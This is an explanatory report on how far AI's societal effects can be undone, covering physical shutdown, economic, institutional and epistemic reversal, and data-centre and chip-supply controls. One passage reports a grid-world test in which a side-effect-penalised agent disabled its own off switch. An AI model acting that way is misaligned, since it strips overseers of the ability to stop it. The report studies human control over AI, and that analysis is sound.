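# What can be undone after AI changes a society: physical, economic, institutional and epistemic reversal

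## Why does human control over AI depend on being able to undo things?

Reversibility is the ability to stop a change and restore what it damaged. How fully people can do this depends a great deal on what they are trying to undo. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often treat reversibility as the last safeguard, on the view that humans remain in charge as long as they can undo whatever goes wrong.

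A small case from 2025 shows that some ways of releasing an AI model are easier to undo than others. On Friday, 31 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to the head of Google, complaining that the company's AI model Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. But Google had also published Gemma as a file for anyone to download, and its smallest version, as VentureBeat reported, suits phones and laptops. Once downloaded to a laptop, the model can run without anything from Google.

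Blackburn saw the difficulty. Her second letter, in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), pointed out that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. She put the number of people who had downloaded it at more than 200 million, though that figure may well count downloads, and one developer can download many times. Her demand was "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google could do that on its own servers. It had no way of doing it on other people's machines. (Nor did it try: it left Gemma available to developers, the group for whom it said it had built the model. Withdrawing the file that same evening would have stopped new downloads from Google and left the existing copies working.)

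### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and computes an output. Programmers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. They run a vast number of examples through it while an algorithm gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

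Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model through a website or an app can alter, restrict or stop the service at any time. If it publishes the weights instead, as with Gemma, the model is called an open-weight model. Users can then copy it, modify it and host it themselves without the developer seeing or influencing what happens, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. They can also remove its safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight models, names fine-tuning as one way to do so.

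Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a firm's payment system, and set to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. People who put an agent to work usually give it some authority, such as the power to approve refunds. They can stop the program in a moment, but then someone who knows how to approve refunds has to take over.

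### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through many small replacements of people by machines, each sensible enough on its own, without any powerful AI system suddenly turning on its builders. The paper holds that economies, states and cultures now serve human wants tolerably well because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to run at all, which limits how badly they can treat them. AI that does the work better and more cheaply weakens both people's influence over these systems and the systems' need for people. Humans would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and the loss could become effectively irreversible even if every AI system along the way did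 what its user intended.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of that output goes to pay for labour, a share that has held for over a century. People earn a living by supplying what others buy, and they spend their earnings on what others supply. If AI takes over the labour, then by default money stops flowing mainly to workers, and most people lose their main means of influencing what the economy produces. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a firm that does not, and governments feel a similar pressure from rival governments.

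This is also why Kulveit and colleagues do not think obedient AI would solve the problem. The AI systems that set prices and screen job applicants can each follow their instructions perfectly while the economy drifts away from what people need. The drift may also be hard to notice. In the milder version of the scenario, which the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people grow richer in absolute terms while their share in decisions shrinks.

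The loss of human control would be permanent mainly because people would have to reverse it with tools that are becoming less effective. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers' money matters. Repairing one kind of damage can also cause another. If a government taxes AI companies' profits and pays every citizen an income, it eases the economic loss, but citizens then depend on a state that depends much less on them. Governments have stayed responsive partly because they depended on their people.

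The case that drift will happen seems stronger than the case that it would be permanent. Competitive pressure to automate is familiar and requires no exotic technology, but permanent drift has no precedent. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes in history depended on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs, so the past cannot show what happens once regimes no longer depend on people. Their paper presents an argument about mechanisms and reports no experiment, and the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning is labelled *Position* in its title. They believe that people can still intervene, but add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

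### Delegation and loss

Without permanence, disempowerment by AI would be much more like ordinary delegation. People often hand decisions to others, such as doctors and pension funds, and nobody calls a patient under anaesthetic permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) splits the route to permanent disempowerment into four steps: consequential authority passes to AI, human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the condition becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. On this account, a society that has delegated a great deal to AI may still be in control if it keeps the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

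Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can be in control without commanding every AI system, and they can lose control to unsophisticated software if it disrupts their plans. People must also be able to reset their goals when those goals turn out badly. Because every complex system sometimes fails (people miss trains, governments lose elections), Chin and colleagues conclude that the most important question about a failure is whether those affected can recover.

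The effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. If people could tell in advance which uses of AI would go wrong, they could avoid those uses and would seldom need to undo anything. Reversibility helps with the difficulty of changing a technology already in wide use, even when nobody predicted its effects correctly.

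So the ability to reverse course is plausibly the core of human control over AI, but there are at least three objections to this view.

One objection is that people often lose the ability to go back without being worse off. Few can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, an example that Chin and colleagues use, but matches have made everyone better at lighting fires. An irreversible change threatens control only if nothing replaces what was lost, or if the replacement can fail or come under someone else's control. This narrows the claim considerably but does not refute it, since a society that has lost both its matches and the older skill is in real difficulty.

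Being able to undo a change may be necessary for human control over AI, but it isn't sufficient. People also have to notice that something is wrong and want to change it, and AI can influence both. Someone whose opinions have shifted after years of reading what an algorithm selected may be able to go back but not want to. It is doubtful that this person is in control, even though they could still undo the change.

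The last objection is that an official route for reversal can do harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution opens a formal channel for objections to its AI systems, gains public trust by doing so, and uses that trust to delegate still more to AI. This mechanism is conjectural but plausible. A right of appeal that never changes an outcome does harm if it persuades people that they could change one. Reversibility therefore has to mean that people could actually carry out a reversal, with the staff and money to do it.

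The same paper proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would cost so much for so long, compared with using the AI, that no institution could justify it. Where the threshold lies for any real system is unknown, and *Policy myopia* poses it as a research question. Still, the idea suggests that institutions could lose the ability to reverse their dependence on AI without anyone deciding to give it up.

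### Four kinds of undoing

Whether we can undo AI's effects on a society depends on what kind of thing has changed, so it helps to sort reversals by what has to change back.

| Kind | What has to change back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Machines and software stop running | Google takes Gemma off AI Studio |
| Economic | Work returns to people or to other tools | Klarna commits to rehiring customer-service staff after replacing many of them with AI |
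| Institutional | An organisation takes back its power to decide | A government moves the drafting of its laws from AI systems back to officials (hypothetical) |
| Epistemic | Knowledge, beliefs or the public record return to an earlier state | Users of X turn off its algorithmic feed, but their shifted political attitudes persist |

Chin and colleagues describe the case of Klarna, a payments company that reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. The assistant dealt with routine queries in under two minutes, while human agents had averaged eleven. Then service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far. Klarna could go back to human agents because it could still hire people who knew how to do the work. If every comparable firm had made the same switch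 ten years earlier, money alone might not have been enough to bring human agents back.

The institutional example is hypothetical, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. If AI systems come to draft and interpret most legislation, the law may grow too complicated for people to work with unaided. A parliament could then vote to return this work to people and find that its own officials could not understand the existing laws.

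Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues studied roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed, which ranks posts by predicted interest, moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Turning off the algorithmic feed fully reversed the physical change but not the epistemic one. This is a single experiment on one platform, and it does not show whether the effect would last for years.

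Skills are partly an economic matter and partly an institutional one. Workers sell their skills, so the supply of a skill responds to wages and to what employers expect to need. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, so the skill begins to disappear before AI can do the job. But higher wages alone do not produce a surgeon. Training one also takes older surgeons to teach, and teaching hospitals and examining bodies that somebody has to keep running.

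Released model weights fall between the physical and the epistemic. They are stored on a disk and do nothing without a processor, so wiping the disk destroys that copy. But they are also information, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. Undoing a release would therefore require finding every copy, while anyone who still had one could keep making more.

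## What makes a change reversible, and how can that be measured?

How reversible a change is depends on what people want back and what they would give up to get it. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Its scale runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. A clinic that tries out an AI note-taker on a monthly subscription is still flexible. If it signs a five-year contract and rebuilds its patient records around the software, it becomes rigid and can go back only with difficulty. Preclusion would mean that going back is conceivable but not possible in practice, perhaps because nobody is left who could keep the records by hand. Absolute irreversibility is rarer, but examples include the extinction of a species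 and the disclosure of a secret that everyone has since read.

Where a change falls on this scale depends on three variables: how long its impacts last, how hard it would be to revoke, and how well something else can replace what was lost (substitutability). A high score on one can matter little if another is low. For example, nobody can get back an afternoon lost to a computer failure, but few people mind because the impact is short.

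Of the three, revoking cost is the easiest to measure. Verbruggen makes it depend on time, so a decision that costs little to undo in its first month may be very expensive to undo in its tenth year. Mielniczuk and Pi discuss a similar idea in *Reversal Costs* (2016) and call it neglected, although such costs lie behind every decision. Only part of the revoking cost can be measured in money. Verbruggen finds cost–benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for very complex ones, where people have to trade off things that have no price.

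A change can also become harder to reverse without anyone noticing. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members work either with their own skill or with AI, and tend to copy peers who do better. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. If an expert's work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they go back only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32, at the model's default speed of relearning. So an AI tool could become much worse than the experts it replaced and still keep its users. The first person to give it up has hardly any skill left and does worse than their peers, so others are unlikely to copy them. This result comes from a model, not from real workplaces, and the people in the model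 cannot plan ahead. An employer who remembered how good the experts had been might pay for retraining long before the value fell to 0.32.

### The same thing, or something that does the same job

People probably disagree about whether a change can be reversed largely because they disagree about what can substitute for the thing that was lost. For Verbruggen, that depends on how much weight they give to the thing's strict identity and how much to its function. Suppose a local newspaper replaces its court reporter with software that summarises judgments, and then regrets it. If readers only want someone to cover the trials, the paper can easily undo the change by hiring another reporter. If the paper wants the original reporter, who spent twenty years getting to know every clerk in the building, it may be too late to get her back.

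If reversing a change means getting back the identical thing, almost every change is irreversible. Requiring only that the function be restored counts too many changes as reversible, because people value some things for themselves, such as a family home or a burial ground, and a replica does not make up for the loss. It is also easy to define a function too narrowly. If a second company's AI takes over from the first at a public agency, the public gets answers again, but the agency is no closer to having staff who can tell whether those answers are right.

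Exact restoration is most realistic inside a computer, and even there it requires three conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which grades the actions of AI agents by how far someone can undo them, lists these conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the change must already have the power to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup meets only the first condition, and it does nothing about a message that somebody has already read.

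Exact restoration can also be the wrong goal. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which an agent edited a text file and another writer then added legitimate work. Putting back the saved copy restored the original but erased the later work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not merge them when they overlapped. A country that restored its old registers exactly after a few years of using AI would face the same problem on a larger scale, because it would erase the records of people moving house, having children and starting to draw pensions since then.

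### Stopping a technology and undoing its results

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, considers a technology reversible only if a society can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable results. He treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society, and experimenters should be ready for it to go wrong.

A society can meet the first condition without the second. American utilities virtually stopped ordering nuclear reactors at the end of the 1970s, but existing reactors kept running and radioactive waste kept accumulating.

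Bergen ranks four ways of undoing bad results by how close they come to a true reversal. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover largely on its own. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild what it damaged. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it. Compensation means paying the victims when even containment fails.

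Most countries with nuclear power plan to bury their high-level waste deep in stable rock. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes two abilities that people easily confuse. Reversibility is the ability in principle to undo decisions made during the repository's development. Retrievability is the ability in principle to remove the waste once it is underground.

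The ability to reverse a decision and the technical ability to recover what it changed can exist separately. A parliament could cancel a half-filled nuclear waste repository while the waste already sealed inside stayed where it was. Or engineers might be able to dig the waste up, but the country might have nowhere else to put it and no licence to move it. With AI, a ministry could stop using an automated system for visa decisions but be unable to give back the years that families spent apart. It could also keep a perfect copy of its old software but be unable to return to it because the law is now written for the new one.

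The Nuclear Energy Agency calls geological disposal of nuclear waste "in principle always a reversible technology", since people could recover the waste even long after closure, given enough determination, money and engineering. Bergen judges it practically irreversible, for two reasons. The first is lock-in, where past commitments make it very hard to switch to anything else. In the United States, for example, burial remained the favoured plan even after the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had failed. The second is that burial contains the waste without eliminating it, and makes it harder to reach if a way of eliminating most of it becomes available. One technique under development might cut how long the waste stays dangerous to between 500 and 1,000 years, but it would be of little use for waste already set in glass behind a backfilled tunnel.

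Bergen's test seems the better one for policy, because it concerns what an authority could reasonably do and not only what is physically possible. His evidence of lock-in comes from one country, and some of it is only that nothing better exists yet. Still, the United States had no working repository for civilian waste when he wrote, so a country's laws, research budgets and expertise can apparently lock it into a technology it has hardly used.

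The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that flexibility shrinks with time, and says reversal should take reasonable effort but need not be painless. It recommends fixed points at which decision makers reconsider earlier choices, using criteria agreed in advance. Among the national programmes it surveyed, it also found general agreement that a nuclear waste repository must qualify as safe without relying on the option to retrieve the waste later. The same rule would suit AI, because being able to switch a system off later is a poor reason for deploying it before anyone has shown it to be safe.

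### Irreversible for whom, and over what period?

Whether a change is reversible depends on the money, skills and values of the person or community affected, so a change that one group can reverse may be irreversible for another. If replacing a failed AI system costs $6 million, a national tax office can pay, while a small town may have to keep using the system. An important threshold is the point at which the people affected can no longer put things right themselves and need outside help. The people who could afford to reverse a change are sometimes the ones who profit from it. Losses can also compound. A town that has spent its reserves on undoing one harm will find the next one harder to undo, even if it is no bigger.

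Reversibility ratings can differ even for single computer operations. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings in a draft registry of software tools that AI agents use, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Sufi agreed with the registry on only 75 and chose a less reversible rating for 67. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the result. One author's AI-assisted review cannot settle which ratings are right, but it suggests that a rating means little until someone has written those assumptions down.

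The word "irreversible" has a longer history in research on environmental damage, but scientists in that field often don't state such assumptions either. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. They found 91 that made substantive use of either concept, of which 74.7% gave no definition. Some articles used "irreversible" to mean that a return was impossible in any circumstances, as with extinction. Others meant that a return would take too long to matter to people, and what counted as too long varied enormously. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a political time horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

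Whether a change counts as reversible can depend on the definition. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The older one calls a change irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the damage took, and the newer one if recovery takes much longer than the timescale of interest. Both can be applied loosely to a profession that loses a skill in five years and needs twenty to regain it. The loss is irreversible by the older definition, but reversible by the newer one for anyone planning fifty years ahead.

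Buhr and colleagues also found that the word usually implies that the new state is bad, and that it is sometimes used mainly to raise alarm. Of 319 further articles that used the terms only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning. Debates about AI also mix description with warning. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, do both when they write that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. The warning may be justified, but the description still needs a timescale and a statement of who would be unable to go back.

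### Relative reachability

Researchers who build AI agents have needed a measure of reversibility precise enough to program. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to stop an agent from doing needless damage on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase in its path. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's score when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach.

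The reachability of a state is a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the world is already in that state and 0 if no series of actions leads there. Otherwise, it falls with each step on the shortest route there. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Krakovna and colleagues used, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state a hundred steps away scores about 0.37. Without a discount, any state the agent can reach with certainty scores 1, however many steps it takes.

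The penalty compares the present situation with a baseline, such as the situation that would have existed if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average, over all states *s*, of max(reachability of *s* from the baseline − reachability of *s* now, 0)

The penalty is the average of how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero. A penalty of 0 means that the agent has made no state harder to reach.

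A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. By that measure, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred, because either makes the baseline unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small simulated grids. In one grid, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could not restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushed. With the simpler measure, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently, while with relative reachability it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

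The choice of baseline also caused problems. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and in some versions put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing. In another test with that baseline, the version that penalised only losses of reachability disabled its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the first two problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

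The measure would miss a good deal if applied to a society. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it treats difficulty as a number of steps, gives every state equal weight, and in its exact form takes too much computation for anything more complicated than their grids. They also note that doing nothing is sometimes a bad standard of comparison, since a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. For a government whose rivals are all automating, it is unclear what "doing nothing" even means.

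The formula also assumes that one agent takes the best possible route back, whereas a society has to get many people to agree on a route and pay for it. It counts a state as reached even if the world is in that state for only a single step, so it doesn't measure whether a reversal lasts.

### An invented example: a benefits agency changes its mind

In this invented example, a government agency employs 400 caseworkers, who decide 480,000 benefit claims a year, or 1,200 each. It brings in an AI system, keeps 60 caseworkers for difficult claims and lets 340 go. Three years later, auditors find that the AI got 24,000 of its 1.2 million decisions wrong, or 2%. They also find that attackers used the system to steal the medical records of 90,000 claimants. The agency patches the faults and decides to return the work to people.

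| Step | Earliest start | Time needed | Finished | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the AI | At once | 1 day | Day 1 | Negligible |
| Replace the software | At once | 9 months | Month 9 | $6 million |
| Hire and train 340 caseworkers | At once | 27 months | Month 27 | $10.2 million |
| Repair wrong decisions | Month 9 | 9 months | Month 18 | $27.6 million |
| Recover the stolen records | No route exists | No limit | Never | $9 million to reduce the harm |

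An engineer could switch the AI off in a day. But 40,000 claims arrive every month and the remaining caseworkers can decide only 6,000, so the backlog would grow by 34,000 a month. The agency therefore leaves the patched system running until enough people can take over.

Those people need software to work in. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes modular systems from ones in which every upgrade requires re-engineering, a new supplier or redesigned work. The same difference would matter when removing an AI system. The nine-month figure assumes a system between these two.

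Hiring takes three months. The experienced caseworkers can then train 85 newcomers at a time. Each group takes six months, so training four groups brings the total to 27 months. Training costs $30,000 per person, and the new caseworkers' wages add about $20 million a year from then on.

Repairing the wrong decisions can't start until month 9, when the new software and the first trained group are ready. Eighty reviewers then need nine months to reopen 45,000 suspect files at two hours each. The review costs $3.6 million, and back payments averaging $1,000 come to $24 million. Resetting the AI would not repair these decisions. As *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, one can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of its actions in the world. The back payments don't return a flat to a family that lost it while waiting for the money.

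The agency can only contain the harm from the stolen records and compensate for it. It spends $100 per person on new account numbers and fraud monitoring, but it cannot replace a person's diagnosis.

The agency is working normally again in month 27, when the last group of caseworkers finishes training. Because the steps overlap, the slowest necessary one determines the date. Repairing wrong decisions costs the most, just over half of the $53 million, but restaffing takes longer. Getting the software ready three months early would save no time, because the reviewers would still be in training. Training twice as many people at once would cut restaffing to 15 months but recovery only to 18, because repairing wrong decisions would then finish last.

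All this assumes that recovery means a working agency that has corrected its mistakes. If the stolen records must also become private again, the slowest necessary step can never be completed. Relative reachability captures this difference for individual states. At a discount of 0.99 per month, the reachability of a fully staffed agency has fallen from 1 to about 0.76, while that of a world in which no outsider has seen the records has fallen from 1 to 0. But an unweighted average would obscure both figures, because it also includes countless states that nobody cares about.

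Recovery time also depends on when the agency decides to reverse the change. If it had changed its mind after six months, perhaps half of the 340 would have come back still knowing the job. It would have trained two groups instead of four, and recovery would have taken 15 months.

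## Can AI systems be physically switched off?

An engineer could switch off the benefits agency's AI in a day because the agency ran one system and controlled it. All AI systems need powered chips, so anyone who can stop the chips can stop the AI. As the number of machines and owners grows, a shutdown gets harder and interrupts more unrelated work. The times below are rough estimates, counted from the moment somebody decides to act.

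| What stops | Who can act | How soon | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Whoever operates it | Seconds | The task it was doing |
| A model that one company hosts | The company, or a government with power over it | Hours | Every product built on the model |
| A data centre | Its owner or operator | Minutes to hours | All other work on the same machines |
| The supply of new AI chips | A few companies and their governments | Weeks or months, while existing chips keep running | New data centres, and perhaps other chips from the same factories |
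| All large-scale AI computing | Many governments together | Months or years, mostly to reach agreement and find the chips | Everything that uses the computing, unless governments exempt it |

### Stopping a copy or a model

Stopping one copy means ending a program. An agent stopped halfway through moving a firm's records leaves them half moved.

Stopping a company's model takes longer, because leading models run in several data centres. The company can do it from its own offices by refusing new requests and ending the running copies, as Google did with Gemma on AI Studio. But it often doesn't own the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and its rival Anthropic as the user. SpaceXAI could cut the power to Anthropic's models there, but only Anthropic could withdraw them everywhere it hosts them.

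Switching off an AI model is usually reversible. A power cut clears the model from the chips' working memory, but the weights remain on disks, which keep their contents without electricity. An engineer can restart the model without retraining it by loading the weights back onto the chips. A shutdown therefore lasts only as long as a company keeps to its decision or a regulator keeps an order in force.

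Because an AI system is easy to restart, its operators lose little by switching it off, even on a suspicion that may prove wrong. For the same reason, switching it off is weak protection against anyone determined to restart it. Deleting every copy of the weights would last longer, but few companies would destroy something so expensive before they were sure it was dangerous.

### The Waymo freeway pause

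In November 2026 California quickly stopped one use of an AI system. On 5 November three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped selling freeway rides the same day in California and also in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply.

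The DMV could act this fast because it already had legal power over Waymo, and it added the restriction to the company's existing deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Passengers also had alternatives, since Waymo's rides on city streets continued (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026) and anyone in a hurry could still take the freeway with a human driver. The order would have been much harder to keep in force in a city that depended on driverless cars.

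It was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. The company had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents in construction zones, then updated its software in a six-week voluntary recall (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In late July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the rides were resuming. Just over three months later, Waymo's cars were driving into construction zones again. The first pause had taken the cars off freeways, but the software update evidently hadn't fixed the problem. The new restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, so the regulator decides when the cars may return.

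Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The stop affected only one company and one type of road, and Waymo complied at once. This is good evidence that a regulator can stop an AI service quickly when the operator cooperates and people have another way to travel, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an operator refuses.

### Stop buttons in European law

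A driverless car that lost all power at full speed would be more dangerous than one that kept driving, so a good stop function has to do more than cut the power. The European Union's AI Act accounts for this in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

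Providers have to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves them some room to argue about what a particular system needs. The duty has also not yet begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By that October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

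Article 14 concerns how a system is designed and who can operate its controls. It does not require anyone to keep a replacement ready, and an overseer with a stop button may be reluctant to press it if nothing else can do the work.

### Large data centres

The largest AI data centres are enormous and easy to find. In November 2026, the biggest listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

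Five sites due for completion in 2027 or 2028 will each exceed 1,500 megawatts if their builders keep to their plans. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts. The others are New Carlisle and Colossus 2 after expansion, an OpenAI site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion. Epoch AI estimates these figures from evidence such as permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

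The owner or operator of one of these sites can shut it down in an orderly way within hours. A government could order the electricity supplier to disconnect it, but somebody would also have to turn off the backup generators. One data centre can be several buildings, which Epoch AI counts together if they are within roughly 10 kilometres of one another and share a hardware owner or operator. A data centre may also serve many customers, so cutting its power to stop one dangerous training run might also stop a hospital's software and a bank's fraud checks.

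As computing sites grow, fewer people have to act to shut down a given amount of computing, but each shutdown also stops more unrelated work. The computing capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Even so, most AI computing is in places that Epoch AI has not mapped. Its notes to *Largest AI Data Center* estimate that at the end of March 2026 the sites in its data held about 26% of the world's capacity, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This unit compares other chips with NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI has looked hardest for the biggest sites, so it has probably missed few of those.

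AI training is easier to stop than everyday use. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and relatively few sites have enough of them. Once the model is trained, a company can run copies of it at many smaller sites. A government that closed a few large sites could plausibly prevent the next leading model from being trained there, but people could still use existing models.

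### Chip supply and a proposed treaty

The chip supply is even more concentrated than the data centres. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A government that could compel any one of these companies could cut off most of the new supply. Chips already in use would keep working, so this would limit future computing but would not help in an emergency. Closing TSMC's factories would also stop its production of phone processors, which a ban on AI chips alone could spare.

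Stopping large-scale AI development everywhere would require governments to control both new and existing chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China to do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

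The proposed treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require countries to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that inspectors monitor. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close.

The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the run further trained a finished model. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors could pause one if they found something alarming. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

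The treaty would stop the development of more capable AI, but people could keep using most existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be enough if simply running an existing model were already dangerous. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more intrusive.

Leaving the chips in place also makes the stop easier to reverse. A country that broke the treaty might be able to build superhuman AI before others could intervene. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But everyone would lose the useful AI that runs on those chips. The treaty would also let members leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means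 to build superhuman AI.

The plan's main weakness is political. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lacked the will to adopt it at the time of writing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause on everyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

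A weaker treaty could simply preserve governments' ability to shut down AI research later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a MIRI-linked document from If Anyone Builds It, mentions this option but advises against it on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. People who are less sure of the danger may prefer it. Governments would need to know where the chips are to shut them down, and that knowledge would be useful even if they never ordered a shutdown. MIRI's suggested path to the full treaty begins with the United States and China each tracking AI hardware at home.

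### Private machines

The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and is set to exclude most home computers. Home computers can still run small models, such as the smallest version of Gemma. Each owner can switch off only their own machine, and no authority has a list of who is running which models. An electricity company could black out a whole district, but that would stop fridges and lifts while laptops kept running on their batteries, and the weights stored on those laptops would survive the blackout.

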